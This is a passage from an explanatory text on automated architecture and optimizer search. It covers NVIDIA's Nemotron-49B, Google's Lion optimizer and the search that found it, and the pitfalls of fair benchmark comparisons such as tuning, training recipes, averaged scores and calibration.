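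Nemotron-51B was trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, and its performance declined on inputs longer than 64,000. To address this, the team gave a second model, Nemotron-49B, extra training on long texts. That model kept 98.3% of its parent's score at 64,000 tokens and 95.0% at 128,000.

Nemotron-49B also differed from its parent in a way that barely showed on two common benchmarks. Before a final round of training on human preferences, it scored 81.0 on MMLU and 8.77 on MT-Bench, close to its parent's 81.7 and 8.84. But on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it scored 65.8 to the parent's 71.7. The final round raised its Arena Hard score to 82.1, so the released model beats its parent there because of the extra training, not the searched architecture.

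NVIDIA has made both models public, so anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the comparison with the parent, which isn't possible for Waymo's networks. NVIDIA also changed TensorRT-LLM, its software for running language models, which was designed for models whose attention layers were all alike. It has since used Puzzle to develop a larger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B. The paper doesn't report how its models perform in a live service.

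### The Lion optimizer

During training, an optimizer receives a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. The standard optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang et al., 2023) describes how a search at Google found Lion, an optimizer that keeps only one running average per weight.

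For a weight *w* with gradient *g* and running average *m*, Lion computes

*c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*w* ← *w* − *η*(sign(*c*) + *λw*)

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

*η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and *λ* controls how strongly the weight is pulled toward zero. The sign function returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If *m* is 0.2 and *g* is −1, *c* is 0.08, so Lion lowers the weight by *η*, apart from the pull toward zero. If *g* is −3, *c* is −0.12, and Lion raises the weight by the same amount.

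#### From small tasks to large ones

The search began with AdamW, written as a short program, and made random changes to it. It scored new programs by using each to train a tiny image or language network, which took up to 20 minutes on one TPU chip. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to test only 20,000 to 30,000, because many were equivalent to earlier ones.

Programs often became too specialized for the tiny tasks. Chen and colleagues checked for this on a task about 500 times as large. In one search, results on the large task began to get worse after only 15% of the run, while the score on the tiny task kept rising. In another, the decline began after 90% of the run, and the best program was better than the first search's. Across 50 searches, those that overfit later tended to find better programs.

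To choose a winner, Chen and colleagues tested promising programs on a task ten times as large as the original, then tested those that beat the baseline on a task 100 times as large. The real tasks could be more than 10,000 times as large, so they also had to test Lion on full-sized models.

People then simplified the winning program. Some of their changes were exact, such as deleting a line whose result the program never used. They removed other steps because they saw no loss of quality without them, which is a statistical judgment. The constants in the original program imply that the running average keeps about 99.8% of its old value at each step, while Lion keeps 99%. This seemingly small change means that Lion's average covers roughly the last 100 steps instead of more than 500. Lion therefore isn't functionally equivalent to the program the search found, but this doesn't undermine the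 later results, because the team ran those tests on Lion itself.

#### How well Lion worked

Lion's advantage depended on the task. On a medium-sized vision transformer, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4%. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, accuracy rose only from 76.3% to 76.5%. For one image generator, Lion matched AdamW's final quality in less than half as many steps.

For language models, Lion's benefit shrank as the training data grew. On two small datasets, Lion reached AdamW's result 1.5 to 2 times as fast. On a much larger internal dataset, three models of up to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text no better with Lion than with Adafactor, another standard optimizer. Chen and colleagues report this limitation and suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when the data is plentiful and good. They also expect no advantage when each training step uses fewer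 than 64 examples.

Lion's memory savings are easier to verify. Training one vision model required at least 16 TPU chips with AdamW and eight with Lion. Lion also usually completed 2% to 15% more steps per second. A company could prefer Lion for these reasons even if it didn't produce a more accurate model.

#### Use in search advertising

According to the abstract, Google has "successfully deployed" Lion in systems such as its search ads model, which predicts whether a user will click an ad. The paper gives no further details about the deployment, including whether there was a live test or whether the benefit was better predictions, less memory or faster training.

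Engineers could test Lion by training two copies of the ads model on the same data, one with each optimizer, and showing their ads to separate groups of users. They would need to compare predicted and actual click rates, both overall and for different types of ads. A model can rank ads correctly and still predict twice as many clicks as they get, which would matter if the system uses those predictions to set prices. Google may have done all this, but one sentence in an abstract is very weak evidence of how it tested Lion.

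### How much of the gain comes from the search

Critics of architecture search have long argued that random search often does about as well as a sophisticated method in the same search space. In a fair test, both methods get the same search space and computing budget, and their best architectures are trained the same way. If random search finds an equally good architecture, the credit belongs to the people who designed the search space.

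This is plausible for a search space like MnasNet's, where each block varies only slightly from MobileNetV2. For example, a block can have one layer more or fewer, so most candidates resemble a network that already works. The MnasNet team attributed its gain to the search space. It reused an earlier project's search algorithm so that any improvement would come from the space, and it expected other algorithms to work too.

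*MobileDets* (2020) also shows how much the search space matters. For object detection running on a phone chip, searching a conventional space improved the accuracy score by 1.6 points over a human-designed network. Adding another type of building block to the space raised the score by another 1.6 points.

Random search does much worse when few candidates work at all. Chen and colleagues tried more than two million random programs in the space where they found Lion, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW. Their evolutionary search beat both random search and a search that could only tune AdamW's constants, although each of these had four times as much computing power. So the gain on the tiny tasks came from neither luck nor better tuning of AdamW.

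For a company, it may not matter whether the search algorithm caused the improvement. Waymo included random search among its methods and needed only a better network. But if random search does as well as a more complicated algorithm, the company could save the effort of building one.

#### Training recipes

A new network can also look better because its developers used a better training recipe. In the Lion experiments, a recipe with stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images) raised AdamW's accuracy on the medium-sized vision transformer from 75.5% to 80.1%. Switching to Lion added 2.0 points under the old recipe and only 0.65 under the new one. A team that compared Lion under the new recipe with AdamW under the old one would report a gain of 5.3 points, most of it from the augmentation.

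Teams can also search for a good training recipe. DeepMind (2019) describes such a search for Waymo's networks, where the usual method is to train many networks with random settings and keep the best. If a team searches for a recipe for the new architecture but not for the old one, the comparison is unfair.

Earlier discoveries have failed when others tested them on new tasks. Chen and colleagues tried PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers that an automated search had found in 2017, on a small vision transformer. With learning rates and weight decay tuned for each optimizer, both reached about 77.4% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for AdamW and 79.5% for Lion. Critics have also warned that gains from changes to the transformer may disappear in another team's code.

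#### Equal tuning for optimizers

Comparing two optimizers fairly also requires tuning each one, because they may need different settings. At the same learning rate, Lion takes larger steps than AdamW, so its best learning rate is often about a tenth of AdamW's. Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer.

Recent work on Muon, a human-designed optimizer, shows how precise such comparisons have to be. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same training loss. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), a language model reached a loss of 2.895 with Muon and 2.943 with AdamW, a difference of 0.048. With eight times as much data, the difference was 0.064.

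Poor tuning can produce a difference nearly as large. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) varies Muon's settings one at a time. In one set of runs, changing one learning-rate schedule setting raised the loss from its best value of 3.296 to 3.334, a difference of 0.038. The two papers use different models, so this comparison is rough. But a researcher who tuned a new optimizer carefully and left one of the old optimizer's settings at a poor value could easily report a gain that would disappear once the old optimizer was tuned too.

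### What an average score can hide

A new network can match or beat the old one's average accuracy and still do worse on a rare group, be overconfident, or make mistakes on cases that the old network handled correctly. The average can also depend heavily on one test.

For a 7.5-billion-parameter language model, the average score across 21 tests of language understanding rose from 61.3 with Adafactor to 61.7 with Lion. The score on one reading test, MultiRC, rose 14.5 points, from 44.7 to 59.2. The average of the other 20 fell by about 0.3 points, and ten of the 21 scores went down. Some of these changes are probably noise, but a reader who saw only the overall average could not tell that the gain came from a single test.

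New mistakes can cause trouble even when the total falls. Suppose an old network labels 7,500 of 10,000 photos correctly and a new one labels 7,520 correctly. The new network might have corrected 500 of the old one's errors and made 480 new ones. Software that relied on the old network's behavior could then fail on those 480 photos, much as programs at Google failed when std::sort changed the order of tied elements. Engineers have to compare the two networks photo by photo to find such cases.

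A network's confidence matters when software acts only on answers whose confidence is above a certain threshold. Two networks may both be right 75% of the time, but one may assign its answers 75% confidence and the other 95%. A system that acts on anything above 90% would ignore the first network and act on all of the second network's answers, including the 25% that are wrong. Engineers can detect this overconfidence by grouping answers by confidence and checking what percentage of each group is correct.
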